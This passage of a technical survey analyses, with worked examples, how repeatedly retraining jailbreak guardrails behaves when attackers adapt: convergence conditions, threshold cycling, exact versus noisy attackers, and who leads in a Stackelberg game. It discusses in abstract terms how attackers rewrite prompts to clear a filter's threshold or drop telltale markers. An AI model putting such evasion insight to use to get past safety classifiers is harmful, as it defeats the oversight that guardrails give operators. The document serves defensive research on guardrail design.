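For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails without it. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome of y = εθ. If the current weight θ is positive, so is y, and the best refit is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit is θ = 1. The weight alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, although 0 is a stable point. Because the loss has no curvature, even a tiny shift in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. In another example, the loss is strongly convex but has a kink, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

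A simple example shows what happens when ρ reaches 1. It uses the squared loss (y − θ)² and an outcome of 1 + εθ, with no limits on θ. Refitting changes the weight from θ to 1 + εθ, and ρ equals ε. When ε = 1, each round adds 1 to the weight and no stable point exists. When ε is above 1, there is a stable point at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining from any other starting point moves the weight away from it without limit.

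The marker filter also has ρ = k, but its attackers react in the opposite direction. Putting more weight on the marker makes the marker less useful, so refitting a filter with weight θ gives a new weight of 1 − kθ, or 0 once all attackers have dropped the marker. An operator who starts at θ = 0 gets the following sequences.

| Round | k = 0.5, full refit | k = 2, full refit | k = 2, moving halfway | k = 2, refit to all past traffic |
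|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| Stable weight | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At k = 0.5, the distance to the stable weight halves in every round, exactly as the theorem allows. At k = 2, a full refit overshoots so far that the weights never get closer to the stable weight. If the operator moves only halfway to the refitted weight each round, the weights do converge, with the same attackers and the same ρ. So ρ < 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

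### Smaller steps and older traffic

Suppose that in each round the operator moves a fraction s of the way to the refitted weight. As long as some attackers still use the marker, the distance to the stable weight is then multiplied by

1 − s(1 + k).

The process converges near the stable weight if s is below 2/(1 + k). This limit is 0.67 at k = 2 and 0.18 at k = 10, so more adaptable attackers require smaller steps. Smaller steps can also converge faster. At k = 0.5, moving halfway cuts the distance by three quarters in each round, while a full refit only halves it.

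This works because the attackers' reaction opposes the change in the classifier. If traffic instead reinforces the change, as in the example with outcome 1 + εθ, the factor is 1 + s(ε − 1). When ε is above 1, this factor is above 1 for every positive s, so small steps only delay the divergence. The ratio ρ can't distinguish these two cases because it measures how strongly traffic reacts, but not in which direction.

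Perdomo and colleagues also study repeated gradient descent, in which the operator takes a single gradient step on the current data and then deploys. (For the marker filter, a gradient step of size s is the same as moving a fraction s of the way.) Their convergence guarantee for this procedure requires even lower sensitivity than their guarantee for full refitting, and none of the four sensitivities in the credit simulation is low enough. With the step size used in that simulation, gradient descent still converged at small sensitivities, though more slowly than refitting, but diverged at large ones.

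An operator can get a similar damping effect by keeping old data. Khorsandi and colleagues have the operator refit to a mixture of traffic from several past rounds. In their version of the theorem, a ratio much like ρ has to stay below 1 for ordinary retraining to converge. Averaging the last two rounds raises that limit to about 1.155, which they call "a modest but tangible improvement". Longer averages also converge under suitable conditions, but two rounds gave the best limit they could prove. They also show that, under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no mixture of past rounds can shrink the error faster than by a factor of about ρ/2 per round on some problems.

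Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much a model's loss changed when the credit data responded to it. Using a window of two rounds instead of one cut this change by nearly half in the early rounds, and some of the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Each further extension of the window helped less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to its length.

The marker filter does better than these worst cases. At k = 1.5, refitting to the latest traffic makes the weight cycle between 0 and 1, but refitting to the average of the last two rounds settles it at the stable value of 0.4. Refitting to all past traffic brings the filter to its stable weight in the third round at k = 2, as the table shows, and in the eleventh at k = 10. The steps shrink because each new round makes up a smaller share of the accumulated data. An operator who adds each month's attacks to the training set and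 keeps all the old ones therefore already damps these swings. But keeping old traffic also slows the filter's response to changes unrelated to the guardrail.

Another way to get ρ below 1 is to increase the curvature γ with a heavier penalty on large weights. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can be destructive and may remove the equilibria worth having. In the marker filter, adding a penalty of gθ²/2 reduces ρ to k/(1 + g) and moves the stable weight to 1/(1 + g + k). If g equals k, ρ is always below 1 and plain retraining settles at 1/(1 + 2k), the weight a Stackelberg leader would choose. But choosing g this way requires knowing how easily attackers adapt, which the leader also needs to know. With k = 0.5 and g = 10, the weight drops to 0.087 and the filter loses nearly two thirds of the benefit it had at the unpenalized stable point.

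### Just above the threshold

Smaller steps let the marker filter settle at a stable point, but it is very unlikely that any fast procedure can find a stable point whenever one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, as is computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but the proof of its existence gives no fast way to find it. A complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

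The point above ρ = 1 where the difficulty begins depends on the precision required. A classifier is δ-stable if refitting it to its own traffic could lower the loss by at most about δ. Hard cases exist with ρ no larger than 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001.

The hard cases look simple because the loss is quadratic, like the marker filter's but with many weights, and traffic depends on the weights through an affine function, meaning a linear one plus a constant. Without limits on the weights, finding the stable point would only take solving a system of linear equations. The problem is hard because each weight is confined to a range such as 0 to 1. One then has to work out which weights end up at a limit, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional weight.

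A more general construction explains why the difficulty begins so close to 1. With the quadratic loss, refitting simply returns the average z of the current traffic, so a suitable choice of traffic makes retraining follow any continuous rule at all. Take some rule T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let traffic respond to θ with

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

The fixed points of T are exactly the stable points. If λ is small, z stays close to θ and ρ is barely above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also use this construction to prove that an operator who learns about the traffic only by deploying a classifier and refitting may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of weights. The proof doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

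When ρ is very close to 1, some methods work better than plain retraining. At ρ = 1, Halpern iteration finds a δ-stable point in a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. It mixes each refit with the original model and gradually reduces the original's share. Another algorithm still works when ρ exceeds 1 by a very small amount, about δ⁴.

These are worst cases, and attackers who push back may be much easier to deal with. In the construction above traffic follows the classifier, with z moving almost one for one with θ. Suppose instead that any change in the weights moves z in the opposite direction on balance, so that the inner product of the two changes is never positive. For the quadratic loss, the squared distance between any two sequences of weights then shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

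(1 − s)² + s²ρ²,

leaving aside limits on the weights. This is below 1 whenever s is below 2/(1 + ρ²), so small enough steps converge at any finite ρ. The marker filter is the simplest instance. Whether real attackers behave this way is an empirical question. The condition could fail, for instance, if people who abandon many different tricks all crowd into the same new one.

The performative optimum is also hard to compute, even in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favourable decision. Earlier work had proved that finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general. Anagnostides and colleagues consider an operator who changes the decision for one type of applicant at a time and stops when no single change improves accuracy. Finding even such a stopping point is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of local-search problems with no known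 efficient solution. Accepting one type of applicant also lets in everyone who can easily imitate it, so each decision affects the value of the others.

It is still unknown how hard stable points are to find in this game, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that they may be easier to find. They prove PPAD-hardness for an extended version in which the operator can also influence what it costs people to change their features, for example through audits and sanctions. Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests is another way to influence such costs.

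### What changes for a neural guardrail

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a neural network guardrail, however attackers respond, because the network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* by working with the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The squared error (f(x) − y)²/2 is strongly convex in the prediction f(x) even when it isn't convex in the parameters. It also makes sense for traffic to respond to a model's predictions, since two networks with different parameters but identical predictions look the same from outside.

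Their condition for convergence is

√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how much rarer any part of the original traffic can become after deployment. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C by defining sensitivity slightly differently. The condition guarantees a unique set of stable predictions if the average of any two available models is also an available model. Networks of a fixed size don't have this property. For them, the theorem requires the left side to be below one half and guarantees only that retraining gets near the stable predictions. The remaining distance depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal classifier.

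In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter kind of sensitivity. They measure shifts in traffic by the χ² divergence, which squares the difference between two probability densities and divides it by one of them. If something occurs under one guardrail but has zero probability under another, the divergence is infinite. They show that earth mover's distance would not be enough, because retraining could then alternate between two models forever at any value of ε.

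Their simulation avoids this problem by construction. It uses the same credit data, with a small two-layer network as the classifier. The network rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk, on a scale from 0 to 1 − δ. A rejected applicant tries again with changeable features copied from a randomly chosen person. Mofakhami and colleagues had in mind social media users who reword removed posts and post them again, and people who rewrite a blocked prompt do something very similar. But random copying can produce only feature values that already exist in the data. Someone who invents a new way to phrase a harmful request creates traffic that had practically no chance of appearing before, so the guarantee no longer holds.

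The numbers are also less favourable to guardrails than they look. For networks, the theory guarantees convergence when δ is above 0.67, and the simulated networks behaved as expected at 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.9, every applicant faces at least a 90% chance of rejection whatever the network predicts. The prediction can change that chance by at most ten percentage points, so the model has little influence on its own data. A guardrail that blocked two thirds of all requests would be useless, and the theory doesn't guarantee convergence at lower values of δ.

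*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) drops the limit on how strongly a deployed model can shift the mix of features. It still assumes that no model can make a previously impossible input possible, or a possible one impossible, so new kinds of jailbreak are a problem for both approaches.

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attackers and don't react to the guardrail, which can help retraining converge. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers this case. If a share α of the traffic doesn't respond to the classifier, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, where ρ now describes only the traffic that does respond. With a ρ of 50 for attackers, retraining would still converge if 99% of requests came from people who never adapt, because the factor would be 0.5. However, the stable point can move if the non-reacting traffic changes for other reasons.

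The marker filter can converge under retraining and still miss every jailbreak. Let k = 2, and suppose that only 1% of requests are jailbreaks. The average product z of marker and label is then 1 if all jailbreaks carry the marker and 0.98 if none do, because benign requests dominate the average. Retraining moves the filter's weight from 0 to 1 to 0.98, where it stays. At that weight every attacker has dropped the marker, and the filter scores every jailbreak as benign. It converges quickly because jailbreaks hardly affect its loss. An operator can give jailbreaks and benign requests equal influence by counting each harmful request 99 times in training, but then the weight cycles between 0 and 1 again.

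Mofakhami and colleagues point out that people often respond to decisions rather than to the predictions behind them, which is a further gap between their theory and its applications. Jailbreak writers usually respond this way, since they see only whether a request goes through. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the score is enough to reverse that decision.

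## A hard threshold: when retraining never settles

Applicants in the credit simulation gain from every small reduction in their score, but a guardrail either blocks a prompt or allows it. An attacker therefore gains no more from just missing the threshold than from missing it by a long way. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that when people know exactly where such a threshold is and respond to it, retraining may have no stable point to reach.

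### To the boundary or not at all

Each person in the model has a feature value x and gets a reward for being accepted. Changing x to x′ has a cost that grows with the distance between them. Someone below the threshold θ gains nothing by moving only part of the way, and moving beyond θ adds cost but no reward. So the person moves exactly to θ if the reward covers the cost, and otherwise stays put.

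This leaves many people exactly at θ and none in a band just below it. The usual refinements of the model do little to change this. Differences in people's costs affect who moves but not where they move to. People who settle for an approximately best response may overshoot the threshold slightly, but they never stop short of it.

Suppose that people with a higher x are more likely to be qualified, and let θ₀ be the value at which a person is as likely to be qualified as not. If everyone adapts, stable thresholds exist. Lowering the threshold slightly changes nothing because the band below it is empty. Raising it slightly rejects the whole pile at the threshold, which doesn't help if at least half of the people in it are qualified. Any threshold high enough to meet that condition is at least locally stable, meaning no small change improves it.

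Suppose a randomly chosen share p of the population never adapts, so some people remain in the band. If θ is above θ₀, most people just below the threshold are qualified, and the operator gains by lowering the threshold to let them in. If θ is at or below θ₀, most people in the pile are unqualified, and the operator gains by raising it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is even locally stable for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Retraining raises the threshold from θ₀ in the smallest steps available until it reaches a turning point, then drops it back to θ₀. The turning point is higher when p is smaller, so the swings are widest when nearly everyone adapts.

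In a simulation of 100,000 people, half were qualified, with features centred on 1, and half were unqualified, with features centred on 0. Retraining converged when everyone adapted, but it swung substantially when just 1% of people did not.

### A guardrail that retrains in circles

In this model, the people who don't adapt are a random sample of the population, but in guardrail traffic they are mostly benign users, who have no reason to disguise anything. An example shows that the result also holds in this case.

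Suppose a guardrail scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how harmless it looks, and passes prompts that score at or above θ. Benign and malicious prompts are equally common. Benign scores have density 2x and malicious ones 2(1 − x), so benign prompts tend to score higher. Attackers know the threshold and can raise a prompt's score by up to 0.2, but they raise it only as far as needed to pass. Benign users don't change their prompts.

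A threshold of θ then blocks a share θ² of benign prompts. It passes every malicious prompt that originally scored at least θ − 0.2, which is a share (1.2 − θ)² for thresholds of 0.2 or more. If both mistakes count equally, the error rate is

[θ² + (1.2 − θ)²]/2 = 0.36 + (θ − 0.6)².

Before any guardrail exists, attackers have no reason to change their prompts, and the operator expects an error rate of 0.25 + (θ − 0.5)², which is lowest at a threshold of θ = 0.50. The operator then repeatedly collects the latest traffic and chooses the best threshold for it among multiples of 0.01. The threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01, falls to 0.40, returns to 0.50, and starts again. The table shows some of the twelve versions in this cycle.

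| Threshold | Benign prompts blocked | Malicious prompts passed | Error on training data | Error after attackers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 49% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| 0.51 | 26% | 48% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.59 | 35% | 37% | 25.8% | 36.0% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 36% | 26.0% | 36.0% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 64% | 26.0% | 40.0% |

At a threshold of 0.50, attackers whose prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.50 rewrite them to score exactly 0.50. These prompts make up 24% of all malicious prompts. If attackers did not adapt, a threshold of 0.51 would block all of these prompts and only another 1% of benign prompts, so the operator expects an error rate of 25.0%. But once the operator deploys it, nearly all of these attackers raise their scores by another 0.01. The new threshold stops only those whose prompts originally scored between 0.30 and 0.31, because they can't raise their scores enough to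 reach it. The actual error rate is 36.8%.

The next nine updates work the same way. Each increase blocks more benign users, and no malicious prompts remain in the 0.2 below the threshold. When the threshold reaches 0.60, the band from 0.40 to 0.60 contains 20% of benign prompts, and the pile at 0.60 contains 20% of malicious ones. The operator could raise the threshold to block the pile or lower it to 0.40 to release the benign prompts. The two gains are equal, but raising the threshold to 0.61 also blocks the prompts that originally scored between 0.60 and 0.61, most of which are benign, so lowering it is slightly better on this traffic.

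With the threshold at 0.40, attackers only need to rewrite prompts that originally scored below 0.40. The traffic above 0.40 looks the way it did before the guardrail existed, so the best threshold is again 0.50.

No threshold is stable in this example, because everyone clustered at the threshold is an attacker and raising it slightly always appears to get rid of them. Smaller steps only make the cycle longer. With steps of 0.001, the climb from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 100 updates instead of ten.

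This cycle is also harder to stop than the one that arises when a few random users never adapt. If benign users could also raise their scores by 0.2, retraining would move the threshold from 0.50 up to 0.60 and keep it there, since half of the pile would then be benign. If 1% of all users, chosen at random, never adapted, the threshold would fall from 0.60 back to 0.50 and the cycle would start over. But the expected gain from that drop is only 0.01 percentage points, and an operator who ignored such small gains would stay at 0.60. When only attackers adapt, the expected gain from dropping from 0.60 to 0.40 is ten percentage points, which no sensible operator would ignore.

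### Committing to 0.60

The error rate after attackers respond, 0.36 + (θ − 0.6)², is lowest at θ = 0.60. A Stackelberg leader would choose this threshold and have an error rate of 36.0%, compared with an average of 36.7% over the retraining cycle. The gain is small, but committing to one threshold also keeps the share of benign prompts blocked constant, whereas it varies between 16% and 36% over the cycle. Retraining reaches a threshold of 0.60 once per cycle, but the next update changes it.

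The leader would do much better if benign users adapted too. At a threshold of 0.70, everyone who originally scored at least 0.50 could get through, and the error rate would be back at 25%. Benign users between 0.50 and 0.70 would have to rewrite their prompts. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the average effort that qualified people must spend to be accepted the "social burden". They prove that, within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming perfectly informed agents leads to the highest optimal threshold and therefore the highest burden. When benign users don't adapt, they have more prompts blocked instead, 36% at a threshold of 0.60 compared with 25% at 0.50.

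This example is consistent with the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, even though the sensitivity of the traffic is at most 0.38, because the theorem requires a strongly convex loss and a count of errors is not even convex. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts the pile by only 0.01, which is a small change in earth mover's distance. But the pile is 12% of all traffic, and a threshold either passes all of it or blocks all of it. Jagadeesan and colleagues give a similar example, with a linear cost and uniformly distributed features, where sensitivity is finite and no stable point exists.

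### Attackers who misjudge the threshold

Jagadeesan and colleagues replace exact responses with noisy ones to restore a stable point. Each person responds as well as possible to a threshold of θ + η, where η is a personal error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. People who underestimate the threshold may stop short and gain nothing, while those who overestimate it may go further than necessary or give up.

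The noise affects where people aim, so nobody makes a change that takes more effort than acceptance is worth to them. It spreads the pile into a smooth hump and fills in the empty band. A small change in the threshold then affects only a few people's outcomes, and the slope of the error rate varies continuously with both the deployed threshold and the one under consideration. This guarantees a locally stable point. If the operator always moves the threshold a small step in the direction that reduces the error on current traffic, the rule for these steps is continuous and keeps the threshold within the allowed range, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one threshold unchanged.

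Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts in the 1950s. For a single threshold, it can be shown on a square graph of the operator's next threshold against the current one, with the same range on both axes. A continuous curve from the left side to the right side has to cross the diagonal somewhere, and at the crossing the next threshold equals the current one. With exact attackers, the curve runs just above the diagonal up to 0.60 and then jumps down to 0.40 without touching it.

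The guarantee still holds when some people never adapt, provided the error rate on the original population changes smoothly with the threshold. In their simulation, Jagadeesan and colleagues set σ² to 0.1, and the large swings caused by non-adapters subsided. (Another way out is to randomize among classifiers. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that this always allows a stable mixture when the loss is convex, however abruptly people respond.)

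In the guardrail example, the amount of noise matters a great deal. Suppose σ is 0.2, so an attacker's typical error is as large as the most they can raise a score. Retraining then moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.54 and then to 0.53, where it stays. Only about 17% of the attackers who could reach the threshold by rewriting get through, and the error rate is 27.1%. The leader's choice is now 0.52, which has practically the same error rate.

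With σ at 0.1, a threshold near 0.60 is locally stable, and an operator who made only small adjustments would settle there. An operator who chooses the best threshold overall each round ends up cycling through 0.55, 0.61 and 0.40. On the traffic that 0.60 causes, a threshold near 0.40 performs better than 0.60, although every threshold close to 0.60 performs worse. Some noise therefore guarantees that a locally stable point exists, but not that full retraining will find it.

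A leader who expects exact attackers when the real ones are noisy will set the threshold too high. With σ at 0.2, a threshold of 0.60 blocks 36% of benign prompts, compared with 27% at 0.52, and has a slightly higher total error. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this mistake "over-defense" in *Beyond Rational Illusion*. They also describe "under-defense", where people go further than the model predicts and end up where the classifier has no protection against them. Raising a threshold by 0.01 to catch attackers who sit exactly on it is an example of under-defense, because it would miss anyone who had overshot by 0.02.

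### What people do near a cutoff

Jagadeesan and colleagues collected evidence from several settings where people had a reason to reach a cutoff. In 2003, US lenders commonly used a credit score cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, but the distribution of scores shows no visible jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers come. Researchers found no significant jump at the rounding points, even though restaurants can post fake reviews. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks until grading reforms in 2012. Teachers, who knew the exact rule and had exact control over the outcome, caused this by adjusting scores to just above the mark.

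In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, participants used an app that imitated a digital lender and received a reward if it classified them as high earners. Even when the researchers told them the classifier's weights, their responses varied widely, though generally in the right direction. Without the weights, participants often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

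Some of these errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out as they would under the noise model. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which people underestimated the most important feature and overestimated the least important one, more so when there were more features or their weights were less equal. The paper also shows that such errors can hurt the operator if qualified people fall short while unqualified people overshoot. This matters less for guardrails because most benign users aren't aiming at the threshold.

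None of these people were trying to jailbreak a language model, and some attackers have a language model to help them. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, such as hiring and loans. The applicants couldn't see the classifier and followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. In most settings, their scores improved on average by at least as much as the best-response model predicts, but individuals spread their effort across features more evenly and in more varied ways. If the same is true of jailbreaks, automated help makes attackers more effective without leading them all to the same attack.

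### Exact or noisy attackers

On a single attempt, a jailbreak writer is almost certainly closer to the noisy model, because they see neither the score nor the threshold, and it is hard to predict how much rewording a prompt will change its score. Attackers may also rely on what they learned from earlier versions of the guardrail. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers instead of the current one.

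The exact model is more plausible when attackers can try repeatedly. If an attacker disguises a prompt a little more each time and stops as soon as one gets through, the successful prompt scores just above the threshold, even though the attacker never knew where it was. This depends on small steps and many attempts, so limiting attempts or charging for blocked requests should make attackers behave more like the noisy model. An attacker who has a language model rewrite the whole prompt takes large steps with little effort and may well clear the threshold by a wide margin.

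The two models predict different patterns in an operator's logs. If attackers respond exactly, malicious prompts should spike at or just above the threshold, with almost none just below it, and the spike should move with the threshold. In the example with a threshold of 0.50, 24% of malicious prompts score exactly 0.50 and none score between 0.30 and 0.50. If attackers are noisy, the logs should show a smooth hump on both sides of the threshold, which could be hard to see. With σ at 0.2 and a threshold of 0.53, malicious prompts at the threshold are only 14% more common than they would be if nobody adapted, so the absence of a spike doesn't show that attackers aren't adapting.

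An operator would have to look for these patterns carefully. Logs include the failed attempts of attackers who try repeatedly, and these fill the band below the threshold, so the operator should look at each attacker's last attempt separately. The spike would consist entirely of malicious prompts that got through, which look like benign ones until somebody labels them.

Another difficulty is that retraining a real guardrail changes its scores as well as its threshold. Prompts that clustered just above the old threshold may then receive quite different scores, which would blur the spike much as noise does, even if every attacker had responded exactly to the old version. The cleanest test would be to move only the threshold, without retraining the model, and see whether malicious prompts near the old threshold move with it.

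## Which side adapts faster, and so who leads

In the retraining cycles described so far, the operator retrains only after attackers have finished adapting to the deployed classifier. Zrnic and colleagues consider an operator that retrains sooner. They conclude that the order of play depends on how often each side updates, and that a classifier that updates faster than its users becomes the follower in the Stackelberg game.

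### The slower side leads

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the operator chooses the parameters θ, and a single variable μ represents the users' collective behaviour, such as the mix of words that spammers use. In each period, or epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates many times. They call the operator "proactive" when it is slower than the users and "reactive" when it is faster.

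If spammers rewrite their emails once a week and the operator retrains the filter every couple of hours, the spammers' success depends on the filter that their new emails produce, rather than the one they saw when writing them. They therefore do best to choose emails with the operator's reaction in mind, as a leader would. If the filter stays in place for months, the operator has to anticipate how the spammers will react.

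In the convergence theorem for a proactive operator, the operator proceeds by trial and error because it doesn't know how users will respond. In each epoch, the operator shifts the classifier slightly in a random direction, waits for users to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide how far to move the parameters. If the performative risk is convex and users have enough time to adapt, the operator's average loss approaches that of the performative optimum.

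An operator who doesn't wait for attackers to adapt before measuring the loss can choose the wrong weight. In the marker filter with k = 0.5, once attackers have settled, the loss is −0.24 at a weight of 0.6 and −0.21 at 0.7, so 0.6 is better. But an operator who switches from 0.6 to 0.7 and measures the loss before anyone has reacted gets −0.245, and wrongly concludes that 0.7 is better.

This method is also slow. The upper bound on the gap to the optimum shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and for a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that square root is about 41,000. An operator could realistically tune a few thresholds this way, but not a whole network.

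A reactive operator needs only ordinary retraining. Before users act again, the operator refits the classifier until it is the best response to current traffic. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides' average losses then approach their values at the equilibrium where users lead. The theorem assumes that users learn to do about as well, on average, as they would have done with the best fixed behaviour, given how the operator would have reacted to it.

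### When the operator prefers to follow

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower already knows the other side's move. Classification usually isn't zero-sum, and Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can prefer that users lead.

One of their examples is a linear regression in which people inflate a feature to get a higher prediction. Suppose there is a single feature, with a true weight of 1 and a variance of 1, that everyone can raise by up to 2. If the operator leads, people have no reason to raise it by less than 2, so the operator's best weight is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. People gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the operator's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is also 0.4.

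If people lead, they know that the operator will answer a shift of μ with a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). Their gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. They now inflate the feature by half as much, the weight and their gain both rise to 0.5, and the operator's loss falls to 0.25. The example is somewhat artificial because the regression has no constant term. With one, the operator could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone, and the order of play would make no difference.

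Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when users lead in a logistic regression where only people with a negative label can change their features. They simulated this with 100 data points over 50,000 epochs, and the faster side made 200 updates in each epoch. When people could change their feature by up to 2, both sides clearly did better with users leading if 10% or 50% of the people had a positive label. The two equilibria coincided at 90%, and also when people could change the feature by only 1. In another simulation, which penalized changes instead of limiting them, the operator again did better by following, but the advantage shrank as the penalty grew.

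The people with a positive label correspond to a guardrail's benign users, who usually make up far more than 90% of its traffic, so the order of play may matter little unless the operator gives harmful requests extra weight in training.

### Three orders of play for one marker

The marker filter reverses the preference. To compare the orders of play, the attackers need a payoff as well. An attacker who keeps the marker loses θ, the weight that the filter puts on it, and one who drops it bears the cost of changing the habit. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1/k as before, the costs of the share 1 − z that has dropped the marker add up to (1 − z)²/(2k), so the average payoff is

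−θz − (1 − z)²/(2k).

With k = 0.5, this is −θz − (1 − z)². For a fixed θ, it is highest at z = 1 − θ/2, the same response as before. The defender's loss is still θ²/2 − θz, which is lowest at θ = z for a fixed z.

If the defender leads, it chooses a weight of θ = 0.5 and attackers respond with z = 0.75, which gives them a payoff of −0.375 − 0.0625 = −0.4375. At the Nash equilibrium, where θ = z = 2/3, their payoff is −0.556. If attackers lead, they know that the defender will set θ = z, so their payoff is −z² − (1 − z)². This is highest at z = 0.5, where it equals −0.5 and the defender's loss is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125.

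| Order of play | Weight on marker | Jailbreaks with marker | Defender's loss | Attackers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender leads | 0.5 | 75% | −0.25 | −0.4375 |
| Neither leads (Nash) | 0.667 | 67% | −0.222 | −0.556 |
| Attackers lead | 0.5 | 50% | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The filter ends up with the same weight whichever side leads, but it is only half as useful when attackers lead. If the weight stays at 0.5 whatever attackers do, three quarters of them find the marker worth keeping. If the defender keeps refitting, every jailbreak that carries the marker raises the weight for all the others. This gives attackers as a group an extra reason to drop the marker, and they remove it from half of their prompts.

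In the regression example, people want the operator to rely on the feature, so when they lead they try to keep it informative. Attackers want the filter to ignore the marker, so they make it less informative when they lead. A real guardrail probably uses both signs of innocence and signs of harm. Attackers who phrase their requests as academic questions benefit if the guardrail trusts academic language, and a group of attackers that could lead might use such phrasing sparingly to preserve that trust. Reacting fast could then help the defender on signs of innocence but hurt it on signs of harm.

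Attackers also prefer the defender to lead, since −0.4375 is better for them than −0.5. Zrnic and colleagues mention that if both sides want to lead, each may slow down to get the other to move first, until nobody moves. The marker example has no such conflict, because both sides are better off when the operator is slow and resists the temptation to refit.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) describes another reason fast updates can hurt. In its model, many lenders choose between a moderate and a strict credit threshold, while applicants choose whether to improve their applications or, if unqualified, to fake them. Strategies spread when they earn more than average. For one set of payoffs, the population can settle with strict lenders, who earn 17 per applicant, or with moderate lenders, who earn 9.5 because they accept the fakes. When lenders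 adapt as fast as applicants, 30% of starting points lead to the worse outcome for lenders, compared with 52% when lenders adapt five times as fast. This is probably because moderate thresholds pay well until qualified applicants adapt to strict ones, and fast lenders settle on moderate thresholds before then. Couto and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Zrnic and colleagues because their own model has many competing institutions.

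### Whether scattered attackers can lead

Users can easily lead when the model treats their behaviour as a single variable, because that variable already includes everyone's effect on the next classifier. But with 10,000 equally active attackers, one person who drops the marker lowers the next weight by only about 0.0001. Each attacker therefore ignores this effect and drops the marker only if the weight exceeds their own cost. The result is the Nash equilibrium, even if the operator retrains every hour. Fast retraining then gives the defender −0.222 instead of −0.125.

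The attackers' lead would also be hard to maintain. When only half of the jailbreaks carry the marker, a quarter of attackers have given up between 0.5 and 1 in payoff to drop it, although the filter gives it a weight of only 0.5. Each of these attackers would do better by using the marker again.

Against scattered attackers, frequent retraining can even stop a cycle. With k = 2, the weight swings between 0 and 1 if all attackers adapt between updates. But if the operator retrains so often that only a tenth of them reconsider their habits between updates, each update near the stable weight reduces the remaining distance to it by 30%. The attackers' slowness has the same damping effect as smaller steps by the operator.

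A coordinated group of attackers has to be large to change the outcome much. Let k = 0.5 again, and suppose some attackers act together, taking the operator's reaction into account, while the rest act alone. If the group includes a tenth of attackers, the weight falls only from 0.667 to 0.665. If it includes half, the weight falls to 0.629 and the defender's loss worsens to −0.198. Members then have a payoff of −0.543 and outsiders −0.530. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium, but outsiders gain more, so attackers have a reason to leave the group and let others coordinate.

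Coordination does happen elsewhere. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and return once fares have risen. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a learning algorithm may resist manipulation by any one person but still be vulnerable to a group whose members alter their data according to a common plan. But *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that such campaigns have usually consisted of separate groups that differ in size, strategy and aims.

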